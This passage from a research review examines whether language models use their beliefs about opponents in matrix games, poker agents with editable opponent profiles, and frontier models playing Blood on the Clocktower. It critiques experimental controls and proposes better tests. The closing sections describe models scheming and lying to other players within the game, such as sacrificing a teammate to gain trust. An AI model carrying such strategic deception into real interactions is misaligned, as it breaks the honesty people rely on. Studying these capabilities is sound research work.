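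The researchers then wrote the model's internal belief into its prompt, which changed its choices much more but didn't consistently raise its payoff. GameTalk's agents likewise didn't win much more after training to predict better. A change in choices is also weak evidence that a model uses a belief sensibly, since adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt can change them too.

The models often failed to choose the best reply given their own internal beliefs. The researchers give no overall failure rate, but they plot the probability the model gave each choice in 1,000 matrix games. When option A was the best reply, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When option B was best, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. Since A always came first, the models may have preferred either the first option or the letter A.

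This bias also makes the successes less impressive. A player that ignored its opponent and picked A 90% of the time would choose the best reply in 90% of the games where A was best and in 10% of the others. Stating the belief in the prompt made the choices more balanced. Shuffling the options and their labels would show how much of the belief-action gap remains without the bias.

All three models had to answer in a single line, without written reasoning. They are also well behind current models, which usually reason at length before acting. Learning to reason in writing before answering helped a lot on OpenToM, so the gap may be smaller in current models, but the experiment can't show by how much.

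### Editing an agent's notes on its opponents

Lin and Hou's poker players wrote notes on their opponents, but nobody edited the notes to see whether play changed. Wang and colleagues came close to such a test. Their agents kept a profile of each opponent, scoring five traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, from 0 to 1. The researchers prompted the agents to use the profiles, especially when deciding whether to fold, call or bluff.

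The researchers then changed one trait and had the agent make the same decision again:

$$p' = \sigma(\operatorname{logit}(p) \pm 2.5)$$

Here $p$ is the old score, $p'$ is the new one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. An aggressiveness score of 0.5 would become 0.92 or 0.08. After these edits, about 26% of decisions changed, and Wang and colleagues report that 89% were consistent with the expected direction. They conclude that beliefs about opponents affect the agents' decisions.

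Their control experiment gives little support for this. When they repeated the decisions without any edits, almost as many changed as with edits. The table shows the results for aggressiveness, with the first two columns averaged over upward and downward edits.

| | Decisions changed, with edit | Decisions changed, no edit | Change in folds after upward edit | Change in folds after downward edit |
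|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2% | 28.1% | −5.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.8% | 22.6% | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 26.5% | 25.5% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31.6% | 28.6% | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 27.3% | −3.3 | −4.1 |

On average, 25.3% of decisions changed with an edit and 24.6% without one. Wang and colleagues respond that random changes have no consistent direction, whereas the edits pushed play in the expected one. But an agent that uses its profiles should respond differently to a timid opponent and an aggressive one. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 points less often after either edit, and Grok-3-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B also moved the same way both times. Something about rerunning the decisions probably caused these shifts. (GPT-4.1-mini's published changes in folds,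 calls and raises after upward edits add up to 3.4 points when they should cancel out, so at least one of them is wrong.)

The 89% figure may mostly reflect decisions that stayed the same. If an unchanged decision counts as consistent, changing 26% of decisions at random would give about 87% consistency. The individual models roughly fit this pattern. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the fewest decisions and had the highest consistency.

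### Methods, models or games?

The two studies differ more in their conclusions about whether models act on their beliefs than in their data. The poker edits had little or no clear effect on decisions, and steering had a modest effect in the matrix games.

Steering changes activations, while a profile edit changes text that the model can read. This difference should have made the poker effect larger, because the probe study found that models react more strongly to beliefs in the prompt. But the probe study's prompts stated a belief about the opponent's next move or hidden card, while the poker edit changed one number among several opponents' profiles.

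The choice of game probably matters too. In poker, an agent with a terrible hand facing a large bet should usually fold whatever the opponent is like, so changing one trait will often leave the best move unchanged. Differences between models are a less likely explanation, because Qwen3 32B was tested in both studies. In the poker study, its decisions changed about as often without an edit as with one. But it wrote a short explanation before each poker decision and none before its moves in the matrix games, so even for this model, the game wasn't the only difference between the studies.

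A better experiment would use one model and only situations where changing the belief changes the best move. The researchers would edit the belief in the prompt in one condition and in the activations in another, shuffle the order of the options, and repeat unedited decisions to measure how much the model's choices vary by chance. They would also need to edit an irrelevant fact as a control. If only the relevant edit made the model choose the new best move more often, that would be good evidence that it uses the belief.

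### Frontier models in Blood on the Clocktower

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) had current frontier models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Each team consisted of copies of one model.

The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. By day, everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team usually wins by executing the Demon. Most of the difficulty comes from the roles, which give each player a special ability. Some abilities give the good team false information.

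OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did best. It finished about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-430/400}} \approx 92\%$$

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The evil team's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. One teammate had an ability that would keep helping the team after the teammate died, so it privately called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to check confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

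In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good team had identified the Demon, but one evil player had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died. This player joined the accusers instead of defending the Demon, and proposed a test. If the game continued after the Demon's execution, the group should execute the Saint next. The Saint is a good player, but the evil team wins if the Saint is executed. The Saint agreed, expecting the test to prove its innocence. The Demon used its last words to support the plan.

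Patel says that current models are still limited in long-term strategy and reasoning. In both games, the good team made a similar mistake by overlooking an explanation that the evil team had prepared. In the first game, the good team took a correct accusation as proof that the accuser was honest, although a Demon can accuse its own teammate. In the second, it accepted a test that works only if executing the Demon always ends the game.

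No developer is known to have trained these models on Clocktower. If none did, a model doesn't need training on a particular game to plan a bluff with teammates and adapt it to what the other side knows. Training on social games can still help small models. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by He and colleagues won more often than GPT-5-mini in the games it had practised. Such training also lets researchers compare rewards and see what a model learns from each. They can't do this with a finished commercial model, whose training is secret and may well have included similar games.

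On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, each pair of models plays both sides. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as the good team and 74% as the evil team, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil. With only 34 and 26 matches, the difference could easily be chance, but it might mean that finding liars and lying are separate skills, as the Among Us results also suggest.

Patel picked the two Clocktower transcripts from hundreds of games as striking examples, so they show that such schemes are possible but not how often they happen. They also can't show whether the models invented the schemes, because sacrificing a teammate to earn trust is a familiar trick among people who play these games and was probably in the models' training data. Even when the private reasoning closely matches the moves that followed, the transcripts don't show that it caused them.

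The best evidence that a model used its beliefs is a private note by the evil player who stood to become the Demon. The player wrote that if the current Demon died, the "town wouldn't have any way to know" who had taken over. The player's plan depended on the others not knowing. To test this, researchers could replay the game from that moment but have the good team learn about the player's power first. A player using its belief about what the others knew should drop the plan, while one following a familiar script would probably carry on.
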